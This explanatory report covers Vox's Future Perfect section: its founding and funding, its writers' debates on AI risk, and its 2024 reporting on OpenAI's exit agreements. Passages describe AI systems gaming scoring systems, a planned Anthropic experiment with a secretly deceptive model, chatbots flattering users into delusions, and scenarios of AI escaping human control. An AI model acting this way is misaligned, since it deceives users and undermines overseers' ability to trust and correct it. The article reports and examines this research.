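# Vox's Future Perfect and its journalism on AI risk

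## What is Future Perfect, and how does it work?

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, an American news site best known for explanatory journalism. It began publishing in October 2018 with a grant from a philanthropic foundation. It aims to cover problems that affect very large numbers of people or animals and that other newsrooms mostly overlook. These include artificial intelligence, global poverty, factory farming and pandemics. The founders took much of their sense of what is important from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good.

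Two other terms, longtermism and existential risk, come up often in the section's work and in arguments about it. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists connect the two ideas because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. But anyone who thinks a catastrophe could come within decades has reason to worry about it, even without any special concern for the far future.

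AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, which in this report mainly means harm from advanced systems that act against human intentions or escape human control. AI ethics is work on the harms of AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. People in the two fields often study the same companies but have often disagreed about which harms deserve the most attention.

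### How it began

The idea for Future Perfect grew out of a running argument between Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, two journalists who worked together at The Washington Post before Klein co-founded Vox. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, described the argument in *Future Perfect* (2019), a talk to an effective altruism conference a year after the launch. Matthews would ask, while covering some procedural detail of the Senate, whether the story was really important. Klein would reply that if importance were the test, they would write only about malaria.

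Matthews gave a more careful version in the newsletter that marked the section's first anniversary, asking what the staff would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, particularly those not already widely covered. The last condition matters because some important subjects, such as presidential elections, already have plenty of reporters. In the first year, Matthews wrote about pesticide suicides, which very few reporters cover.

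Vox Media's 2026 job advertisement, *Future Perfect Fellow*, includes a third condition. It describes looking for solutions with "actual traction" as well as important and undercovered stories. Effective altruists commonly use the same three criteria to choose among causes: how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much difference more effort would make.

The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy with no particular tie to effective altruism, gave Vox the chance to try this. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the foundation provided $380,000 over 14 months. Matt Herrick, a spokesman for the foundation, told Nieman Lab that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take "big, bold ideas", that new people and organisations with money were stepping forward to bet on such ideas, and that a project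 examining the results was in the public interest. His explanation concerned philanthropy and poverty and did not mention AI.

The section went live on 15 October 2018. Matthews led it with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, and wrote for it alongside Piper and Abby Higgins. Byrd Pinkerton produced the podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, coordinated the newsletter. The first stories included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty, and a piece on epidemics by the official who coordinated the Obama administration's Ebola response.

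The name was a compromise. Piper told the conference that neither side wanted to call the section "Effective Altruism Vox". Effective altruists did not want a news site to speak for them to millions of strangers, and Vox did not want readers to think it picked articles for the good they would do. Piper compared the section to a sports desk, which assumes that its readers care about sport. Future Perfect would likewise assume that its readers cared about the most important questions in the world.

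### What the grant changed

According to Piper, the grant mostly paid for staff time. It funded a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and it let Matthews leave the politics beat to work on the section full time. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said the foundation had not given the team much editorial direction and had simply wanted more coverage of important issues outside the news cycle.

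The grant also made Future Perfect less dependent on page views. Vox made money from advertising, and Piper said that many of its departments had page-view targets. Future Perfect did not need a particular number of page views to keep running, though Vox still sold advertising against its articles, so a popular one was a bonus for the company. Piper said page views were "still pretty important" because writers want readers, but the section was under much less pressure to write whatever would get the most page views.

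When the moderator asked what would have happened without grants, Piper said she thought Vox would have kept the writers but moved them towards subjects that drew more readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. Articles on global health and development tended to do poorly. So, on Piper's account, protection from traffic targets did more for coverage of poor countries than for coverage of AI, which "does pretty well" without help. This was one writer's impression after one year, before ChatGPT made AI a daily news story, but it counts against the idea that Vox covered AI risk only because a donor was paying for it.

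Piper estimated that about 10,000 people would read almost anything Future Perfect published. Global development articles rarely reached many others, but her article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days. Stories about the replication crisis (the discovery that researchers could not reproduce many published scientific findings) also did better than she had expected.

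To assess whether this work did any good, Piper looked at data from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends a short list of organisations based on their results. GiveWell asks donors what led them to give, and in 2018, donors who named Vox gave about $250,000. Piper acknowledged that this figure should be interpreted carefully. It covers all of Vox, which had written about effective altruism for years before Future Perfect launched. Future Perfect was live for only the last eleven weeks of 2018, though these included November and December, when most people donate. The total also excludes anyone who skipped the question or gave directly to a charity that GiveWell recommends. Piper concluded that the money was "somewhat attributable" to Future Perfect and that the 2019 numbers would be a better test.

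Piper was much less sure about the benefits of writing about AI. She told 80,000 Hours that a single 2,000-word article seldom changes how anyone understands a complicated idea. She thought wide coverage might change how friends and family react when a young researcher announces a career in AI safety. If they had read about the subject, they might call the work important, where otherwise they might think of a strange Silicon Valley apocalypse cult.

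At the conference, Piper also described one way publicity could backfire. Readers might come away thinking simply that careless technology companies need regulation. A more complicated account is that anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will face technical problems that could end badly even under rules that look strict. If journalists spread the first account and the second turned out to be what mattered, they might have used up public goodwill on the wrong remedy. Piper asked effective altruists in the audience to email her when an article seemed to do more harm than good.

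### What it publishes

Future Perfect mainly publishes written articles. In 2019 Piper said it ran three or four a week, or five in a busy week, slightly fewer than the rest of Vox because each writer had more ground to cover. On most days Piper sent her editor about three story ideas, and the editor picked one or two. Piper then emailed experts, made calls and tried to file a draft before going home, while she and her editor finished editing the previous day's piece. Vox also wanted every article to make sense to a smart reader with no background in the subject, so writers had to leave out much of the insider detail about effective altruist organisations and explain AI risk from the beginning each time.

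Future Perfect sent out a newsletter twice a week, with introductions by its writers. The first season of its podcast presented unusual ideas for improving the world, and the second covered how donors shape the movements they pay for, "for good and sometimes for ill" in Piper's words. In April 2022 the section launched *Pandemic-Proof*, a series on how governments and others could prepare for the next pandemic. It also began the Future Perfect 50, an annual list of people working on the world's large problems. The editors built the 2025 edition, which had 25 names, around cuts to foreign aid. They called the cuts the most urgent story on their beat in a post shared by Vega (2025), a Vox editor. AI was by then a major story, but the section still devoted its annual list to global health and development.

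Future Perfect has also covered farm animals regularly, though Matthews complained in the anniversary newsletter that animal welfare offers few fresh developments, only "the steady slaughter of billions of animals every year". Plant-based burgers helped, because Impossible Foods and Beyond Meat kept making news, and each product launch gave the writers an occasion to bring up factory farming. Matthews still thought he had written too little about animals in the first year. He praised Piper and her colleague Sigal Samuel for their AI coverage, which he thought put ethics first where others treated it as an afterthought.

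### Who has worked there

When Piper spoke to 80,000 Hours in early 2019, she and Matthews were the team's only writers, and Samuel was about to join from The Atlantic. Those three wrote most of the section's early work. Bryan Walsh became its editor in 2021, after 15 years at Time magazine and a period as future correspondent at the news site Axios. He had also written *End Times* (2019), a book about existential risks including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The team had grown to nine by August 2022, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Vox later promoted Walsh to editorial director over Future Perfect and the technology, climate and world teams, and its editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, credited him with expanding the section and making it more ambitious (Vox, 2023).

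Most of that generation has since left. Piper went to The Argument, a new online magazine, in 2025. That October, Roush (2025) reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was going to Open Philanthropy after 12 years at Vox. On 24 August, Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* that Walsh had taken a job as senior editor and writer at the same grantmaker, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. Samuel is the only one of the three early writers who stayed.

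She is also the section's most prominent writer on AI. In August 2025, Vox advertised for a deputy editor to manage three writers: Samuel, Kenny Torrella and Marina Bolotnikova. Vox Media's *Deputy Editor* listed their subjects, which ranged from ethics and AI safety and policy to factory farming, housing and science. Three reporting fellows on one-year, grant-funded contracts also contribute. The current fellows' term runs from July 2026 to mid-2027, and Vox Media told applicants it expected to "double down" on AI and global health policy.

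It is unclear who runs Future Perfect. Paige Vega became senior climate and Future Perfect editor in November 2025, and the other editor with a named role is Courage, who signed a 2026 Vox newsletter as deputy editor of Future Perfect. Vox Media has also advertised for an editorial director above them, who would oversee Future Perfect, climate, health and a video podcast on ideas. The job listing, *Editorial Director*, describes someone equally able to test an argument about AI governance and sharpen the opening of a story on pandemic preparedness. It is unclear whether anyone has taken the job.

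In May 2026 James Murdoch, the younger son of the media magnate Rupert Murdoch, agreed to buy Vox, New York magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network. The price was more than $300 million for roughly half of the old Vox Media, Manfredi (2026) reported in *James Murdoch's $300 Million Vox and New York Magazine Deal* when the Federal Trade Commission cleared the purchase. His holding company, Lupa Systems, completed the deal in July and put the three businesses into a subsidiary that keeps Vox Media's name and its chief executive, Jim Bankoff.

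Six weeks later Vox laid off four employees. Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*, cited a source who denied that the layoffs were connected to the change of owner. Sharma told staff that the site would concentrate on five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. AI could fit under two or three of these, and factory farming perhaps under the last. Catastrophic risk and how best to give money away don't obviously fit under any of them. Vox had promised more coverage of AI and global health policy only that spring, before the sale, and the fellows it hired to help have contracts into the summer of 2027.

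## What has it told readers about AI risk?

Future Perfect's writers have never shared one position on AI risk. Matthews was sceptical at first and later recanted. Piper thinks that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous but doubts that it is close. Samuel wants AI development to slow down but distances herself from the people most certain of disaster.

### Matthews's doubts in 2015

Matthews first wrote about AI risk three years before Future Perfect existed. In the summer of 2015 he went to EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, and reported on it for Vox in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited effective altruists with saving lives and with taking factory farming seriously. But he found them increasingly preoccupied with preventing an AI apocalypse, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.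 He suspected that a movement full of tech workers had talked itself into believing that computer science was the best way to save the world.

Matthews's main argument concerned expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) could live in the future if humanity spreads to other solar systems and learns to run minds on computers. With that many possible lives, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to do more good than anything a charity could do for people alive today. Matthews imagined giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to control advanced AI. If the gift cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives on average. If it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves 10⁻¹³ lives,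 or almost none. He didn't believe anyone understood AI well enough to tell those two cases apart.

He also described a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. Anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that the wizard is right should apparently pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprinted the example six years later.

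Ryan Carey, an effective altruist who worried about AI, replied within days in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015). He argued that being unsure about a probability is no reason to think it is tiny. Matthews had wondered whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey thought that someone unsure about such questions should guess nearer 50% than 10⁻¹⁵. He borrowed a comparison with American presidential campaigns, in which one volunteer has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody calls volunteering a case of Pascal's Mugging. Carey added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had invented Pascal's Mugging as an unsolved puzzle, and that MIRI had long since rejected it as a reason to donate.

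The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed the smaller of Matthews's two numbers in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He multiplied the chances that a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb would all strike an AI researcher by the chances of a tied election and two lottery wins in a row, and got about 10⁻⁶⁵. He couldn't believe that a donation to an AI charity was less likely to work than that.

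Both replies deal well with the arithmetic but do less to show that a donation in 2015 could have changed anything. When a commenter pressed Carey on this, he conceded that it was "harder" to show and listed some theoretical results, a popular book, money from "eccentric billionaires" and meetings with government officials. Another commenter, who had attended the conference, confirmed that people there used the argument from tiny probabilities. The jibe about computer scientists was weaker. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, pointed out that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields.

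Eleven years after the conference, Matthews (2026) gave up his side of the argument in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He blamed his assumption that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it. He also blamed his distrust of anything that sounded like futurism, since the case for worrying about AI in 2015 rested almost entirely on reasoning about technology that nobody had built.

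Matthews now gives much more weight to forecasts from people who worried about AI early. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose predictions seemed wildly fast to many readers in 2024. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews wrote that the actual figure was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

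Matthews was clearly wrong about how much AI would matter, but his examples don't show whether the people he doubted have made extinction less likely. He named three people he had met in 2015 who went on to do influential work. Two of them, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, did much of it at Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most powerful AI.

### Piper's explainer

Piper had made the case for worrying about AI in Future Perfect's third month. Her explainer, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, came out on 21 December 2018 and covered nine questions. She began by writing that people talk past each other about AI largely because they use the word for so many different things. Giving Compass, an advice site for donors, reproduced the passage.

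Much of the explainer is about what happens when people give a capable system a badly specified goal. Designers have to turn what they want into something a computer can pursue, such as a score, and the score may leave out things they care about. A weak system that exploits this omission is a nuisance, but a very capable one could do enormous damage without malice, because more computers, more money and less human interference would help it reach almost any goal.

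Piper also covered recursive self-improvement. If an AI system became good at AI research, it could help design a better system, which could design a better one still. Progress might then become too fast for people to correct mistakes. The idea doesn't include a timeline. Carey had cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but experts still disagree about when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

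Parts of what Piper told readers in 2018 are now out of date. She wrote that policy planning and collaboration on technical AI safety were badly lacking. By May 2023, the American vice president was meeting the heads of the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's safety researchers had shown Anthropic a draft of their work before publishing it. AI self-improvement is also less hypothetical than it was. In 2025 Piper wrote that AI was doing original research "in limited contexts", and those contexts have widened considerably since.

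### Slow down, or build it to study it?

By 2023 Future Perfect's writers mostly assumed the danger was real and argued about what to do. Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI* appeared in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. She found it odd that some of the researchers most afraid of advanced AI were building it when they could choose not to.

To explain the danger, Samuel imagined asking a very intelligent system to count the atoms in the universe. It might work out that it could do the job better with all the computers on Earth, and release a virus that kills everyone but leaves the machines running. She acknowledged that this sounds far-fetched, but researchers had already documented more than 60 smaller cases of AI systems doing something other than what their designers wanted, such as hacking a video game's scoring system instead of learning to play.

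Samuel then answered three common arguments against slowing down. Technologists often told her that progress is inevitable. She replied with examples of valuable technologies that people have chosen to restrict, including human cloning and some early genetic engineering. American regulators even banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A killed 500,000 people a year.

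These examples show that restraint is possible, but most come from biology and medicine, where review boards and a strong ethical tradition already slow people down. Samuel admitted that the technology industry lacks such checks. In another of her examples, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep nuclear research secret in the 1930s, but fear of a German bomb then led him to urge the United States to start its own programme.

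Fear of a rival is also the usual reason for racing today. A Microsoft executive told Samuel that the United States couldn't afford to slow down because China wouldn't. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought China might actually go more slowly, since its government badly wants technology it can control. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued that if the danger is great enough to make the United States want to stop, China has the same reason to stop and could propose that both do so. She claimed only that such a deal was possible. Samuel also mentioned limiting exports of advanced chips to force China to slow down, but warned that this could make diplomacy harder.

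The last argument was that researchers can't make advanced AI safe until they have some to experiment on. Ajeya Cotra, then an AI analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that this would have persuaded her more ten years earlier, before large language models gave researchers so much to study. She preferred to make systems slightly more powerful, stop for five to ten years while society adjusted, and then repeat. She didn't want one long pause, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and AI might leap ahead when work resumed.

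Piper held a similar view. In *Is it time for a pause?*, published outside Vox that April, she wrote that she would slow AI development immediately and slow it further later (Piper, 2023).

Matthews heard the case for building when he profiled Anthropic for Vox that year. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021 to put safety first. At a meeting in its San Francisco offices, the researcher Evan Hubinger described plans for a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that would deceive its users. Its public goal would be to give helpful and harmless answers, while its secret goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to see whether standard training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, thought it might, because simple deception might be inefficient,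 but they needed a working model to find out.

Kaplan told Matthews that safety researchers badly needed more experiments on the most advanced models. That is a good reason to have access to such models, but Anthropic also had to raise billions of dollars to build them. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, warned Matthews that a deceptive system might pass any test the company devised. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Future Perfect fellow, worried that Anthropic would release stronger models because it wanted a reputation as a top laboratory.

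Anthropic's leaders answered that they were behind OpenAI in releasing products and so couldn't be driving a race. Matthews wasn't convinced, noting that Pepsi sells less than Coca-Cola, but Coca-Cola would behave differently if Pepsi didn't exist. Staff did give him one good example of restraint, saying that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022 and chose not to release it.

Matthews came to understand why the founders had started a company, since Congress would have taken years to set up anything similar. But he was uneasy about leaving such important work to private investors, and he disclosed that one of Future Perfect's own funders had invested in Anthropic. Samuel's sources and Kaplan may both have been right about the research. There was plenty left to learn from the models of 2023, and some kinds of deception may appear only in stronger ones. It is harder to say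 whether studying those stronger models early is worth speeding up the race to build them.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Piper and Samuel described the split between AI ethics and AI safety differently. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) treated them as separate groups with separate problems. One of its examples from ethics was a system that gives women lower credit limits than men with identical qualifications. Safety teams worried about losing the ability to oversee AI as it became more powerful. Fewer companies had safety teams than ethics teams.

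Samuel argued that many present harms are the same problem "writ small". Her example was a hiring algorithm at Amazon that learned to reject women because the company had usually hired men. Its designers had programmed it to find the kind of applicant Amazon had preferred in the past, but Amazon presumably wanted the best applicants. Samuel concluded that even readers who care only about discrimination have reason to want AI to slow down.

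Samuel had shown that the two camps could support the same policy, but they still disagreed about which harms deserved attention. In the same month as Samuel's article, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems, which was close to what Samuel wanted. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most heartfelt criticism of the letter came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce AI's harms to society. These researchers thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to what AI companies were already doing.

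### Two reviews of one book

By 2025 Piper had left Vox, and she and Samuel both wrote about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than all of humanity, would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel they were above 95%.

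Samuel's Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* described both sides of the debate as having worldviews, though its headline criticizes only one. One camp expects superintelligence to end humanity, and the other sees AI as a normal technology that society can adapt to, as it did to electricity. She compared moving between them to looking at the drawing that can be either a duck or a rabbit. Each worldview convinced her while she was reading about it, and she struggled to hold both in mind. She concluded that readers had to examine the assumptions, evidence and values behind each one.

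She found some of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". One is that companies grow AI models more than they build them, by feeding them huge amounts of text, so nobody fully understands how the finished models work. Chatbots had flattered some users into delusions, though nobody trained them to do that, and kept flattering people after companies tried to stop it.

Piper cared less about why people disagreed. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she wrote that the only question that mattered was whether the book was right, and she went through its premises. She accepted that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and compared human plans to contain one to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. She was unsure whether people could make such a system share their goals, and reading the book didn't make her more certain.

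Her main criticism concerned two barely defended assumptions: that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions but has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for clearer warning signs made no sense. If either assumption is wrong, there may be safer options than an immediate worldwide ban. Piper still thought that no company should be trying to build superintelligence. Replying to readers of The Argument, she said she expected GPT-6 and similar models to be notable improvements but "still well short of superintelligence".

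Piper's review is more useful for judging the book, because it identifies the steps in the argument that need more support. Samuel explains why intelligent people can read the same evidence and expect such different outcomes, a question Piper mostly leaves aside.

Walsh had grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war in *End Times*. Samuel made the same comparison in 2023, but added that, unlike with nuclear weapons, people could still choose not to create dangerous AI. In 2026, Walsh asked her how parents can raise children who will thrive in a world full of AI. Courage summarised Samuel's answer as raising humane people, building networks of friends who help one another, and acting now to keep the future in human hands. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) returned to the idea of worldviews, describing AI companies as divided by belief as well as by competing interests, with "accelerationists"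 who want to move as fast as possible at one extreme.

### Keeping score

Every 1 January, Future Perfect's staff publish predictions for the year ahead, each with a probability, and on 31 December they score them. A prediction counts as a correct call if the writer gave it more than 50% and it happened, or less than 50% and it didn't. According to 112.ua's *Future Perfect Predictions for 2025*, the team marked predictions as uncertain when it couldn't resolve them. For 2025, the team got 19 right and 4 wrong, or 83%, according to the headline of Future Perfect's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025).

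This is more accountability than most journalists accept, but the scoring is crude. Suppose one writer gives a 60% chance that a company will release a new AI model by December, and another gives 95%. Both are marked right if the company releases it and wrong if it doesn't, even though a wrong forecast at 95% is a much worse mistake than one at 60%.

Many forecasters use the Brier score to capture that difference. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the probability they gave it, and square the result, so lower scores are better. If the release happened, the cautious writer would score 0.16 and the confident one 0.0025. If it didn't, they would score 0.36 and about 0.90. Future Perfect's total also combines easy questions with hard ones and AI with other topics, so 83% doesn't measure how well the team understands AI.

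### Influence

The EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings on the EA Forum, has included Piper's explainer in its chapter on AI since November 2020. In the summer of 2025, two readers complained in the comments that Vox's paywall had stopped them from finishing. A discussion group set Samuel's article as preparation for a meeting, according to *EA Anywhere Discussion*. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown, pointed its readers to the article because Samuel had interviewed one of its staff, Helen Toner, about the supposed arms race with China.

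Other writers also used Samuel's reporting in their arguments. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* opened with what the Microsoft executive had told her about China and used it to attack the "Because China" argument against regulation. The executive was answering a question Samuel herself had put to Microsoft, so in this case Vox added new evidence to the debate.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed minds. Effective altruists were already inclined to worry about AI when they put Piper's explainer in their handbook. Nobody appears to have measured whether wide coverage made families more supportive of careers in AI safety, as Piper had hoped. Public concern about AI grew after ChatGPT, but almost every news organisation was writing about the subject then, and there is no good way to separate Vox's effect from theirs.

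## What did its reporting on OpenAI reveal, and what followed?

The effects of Future Perfect's reporting on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, are easier to trace. In May 2024, Samuel and Piper published articles on why safety researchers were leaving the company and why so few of them would talk about it. Within a week, OpenAI had changed its exit contracts and told many former employees that they were free to criticise it.

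The trouble began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". He arranged to take most of the staff to Microsoft, and within days he was back in charge and most of the board had resigned. In May 2024, Piper reminded readers that Altman had once praised the board's power to fire him, and wrote that the board had failed to keep him out.

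### Two resignations

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could hold spoken conversations. The next day Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had formed in 2023 to find ways for people to keep control of AI that is smarter than they are.

Sutskever had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman and then publicly regretted it. Leike's message was "I resigned," but Sutskever's farewell was warm. He praised the company's leaders and suggested that he was leaving for a personal project, as Hetzner (2024) reported. He was also confident that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally at least as capable as people.

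Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team, and The Decoder reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would take over from Leike.

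Samuel's article, *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, came out the same day. Her explanation was that safety-minded employees had stopped trusting Altman, while many people on social media were guessing that Sutskever had seen a terrifying breakthrough in the lab. At least five other safety-minded employees had quit or lost their jobs since the board crisis. One insider told Samuel that trust had collapsed gradually, "like dominoes falling one by one".

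Most of Samuel's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappily may not describe it fairly. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April, told her much the same thing under his own name. Leike's public complaint also fit her account, though he blamed the company's priorities and didn't mention Altman. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, connected the departures to the board's earlier complaint that it couldn't trust Altman to share information about safety. Before May, it had been easier to see the attempt to fire him as ordinary corporate politics.

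More researchers left that summer. In August, Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by his own estimate, nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of AI were gone.

### How the exit agreement worked

On 17 May, Piper explained why so few of these people were talking. She reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that she had seen the contract OpenAI gave to departing staff, which included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Technology companies often ask for such promises, usually in return for extra pay when someone loses a job. OpenAI wanted the promise to last for life, and former employees couldn't reveal that they had made it.

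In return, OpenAI let them keep their vested equity, meaning the company shares or share-like units they had already earned under their terms of employment. This equity was often worth millions of dollars and could far exceed a person's salary. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Employees had agreed to part of this arrangement when they joined, probably without noticing. Their hiring paperwork required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, so even a careful reader might have thought it harmless. Employees discovered only when they were leaving that OpenAI's release also barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning that restriction.

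Those who signed also took on a large legal risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduced a clause that made them liable for "all damages" if they broke the agreement. In principle, a former employee who wrote one critical blog post could owe OpenAI more than they owned. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also could not tell whether a former researcher who said nothing was content or had signed.

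Kokotajlo refused to sign, which he said meant giving up money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. A separate confidentiality agreement, which he had signed when OpenAI hired him, still limited what he could say, but he could criticise the company and tell a reporter about the contract he had turned down.

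OpenAI missed Piper's first deadline for comment. After publication, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Kokotajlo thought he had given up a large sum of money, while OpenAI said it had never taken such a sum from anyone. Both could be true, because the threat of losing the money could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

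On Saturday 18 May Altman confirmed on X that OpenAI's exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that the company had never used the provision and said it was already changing the papers. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

### The leaked documents

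Four days later Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked company documents. It reproduced the most important ones so that readers could check them.

In one document, a letter to departing employees, OpenAI told them plainly that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president responsible for staff, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement contract.

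Piper also had the founding papers of the holding company that manages employees' equity. They gave OpenAI the right, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", to reduce a departing employee's vested equity to nothing. The last page has three approval signatures, all Altman's, dated 10 April 2023.

The emails showed how OpenAI used these powers. In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to accept long, complicated contracts. When one asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI replied that it needed a signature by the original deadline. Another wanted two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

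Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it might cancel his equity and warned instead that he might never be able to sell it. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises, and the holding company's papers let OpenAI decide who could take part. An employee shut out of every tender offer would have equity worth millions on paper but no practical way to sell it. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

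The documents make Altman's denial harder to believe, but they don't disprove it. Chief executives sign many papers written by lawyers, and Altman may not have read every clause or known what his staff were telling people who left. Gizmodo went further than the evidence when it wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Still, the terms were unusual and appeared in the papers that governed most of his employees' pay, and three other senior people had signed related documents. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. The company didn't answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress it had caused.

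Kwon's explanation also had a problem. In a leaked message, he had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Lightcap had signed exit papers with similar terms as recently as 29 April, so even if OpenAI's leaders had only just discovered the problem, they kept using the terms for a while afterwards.

### Did OpenAI release everyone?

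On the day the second article appeared, staff questioned Altman and other executives about the contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also sent Vox a much fuller apology. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

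On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it hadn't cancelled any vested units and wouldn't, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

Piper's reporting probably deserves most of the credit for this. OpenAI may already have been planning to change the wording, if Kwon was right that the team had spotted it in April. But it did not tell former employees that they were free to speak until six days after her first article. She could hardly have written that article without people like Kokotajlo, who took a large financial risk before any journalist was involved.

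Some people doubted that everyone had received the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, while only five had publicly reported being released. Some of the former employees on its list were now testing AI systems or advising governments on AI policy. This was a serious concern because someone who can't criticise OpenAI is badly placed to judge its models in public. The post invited anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make other people's silence more informative.

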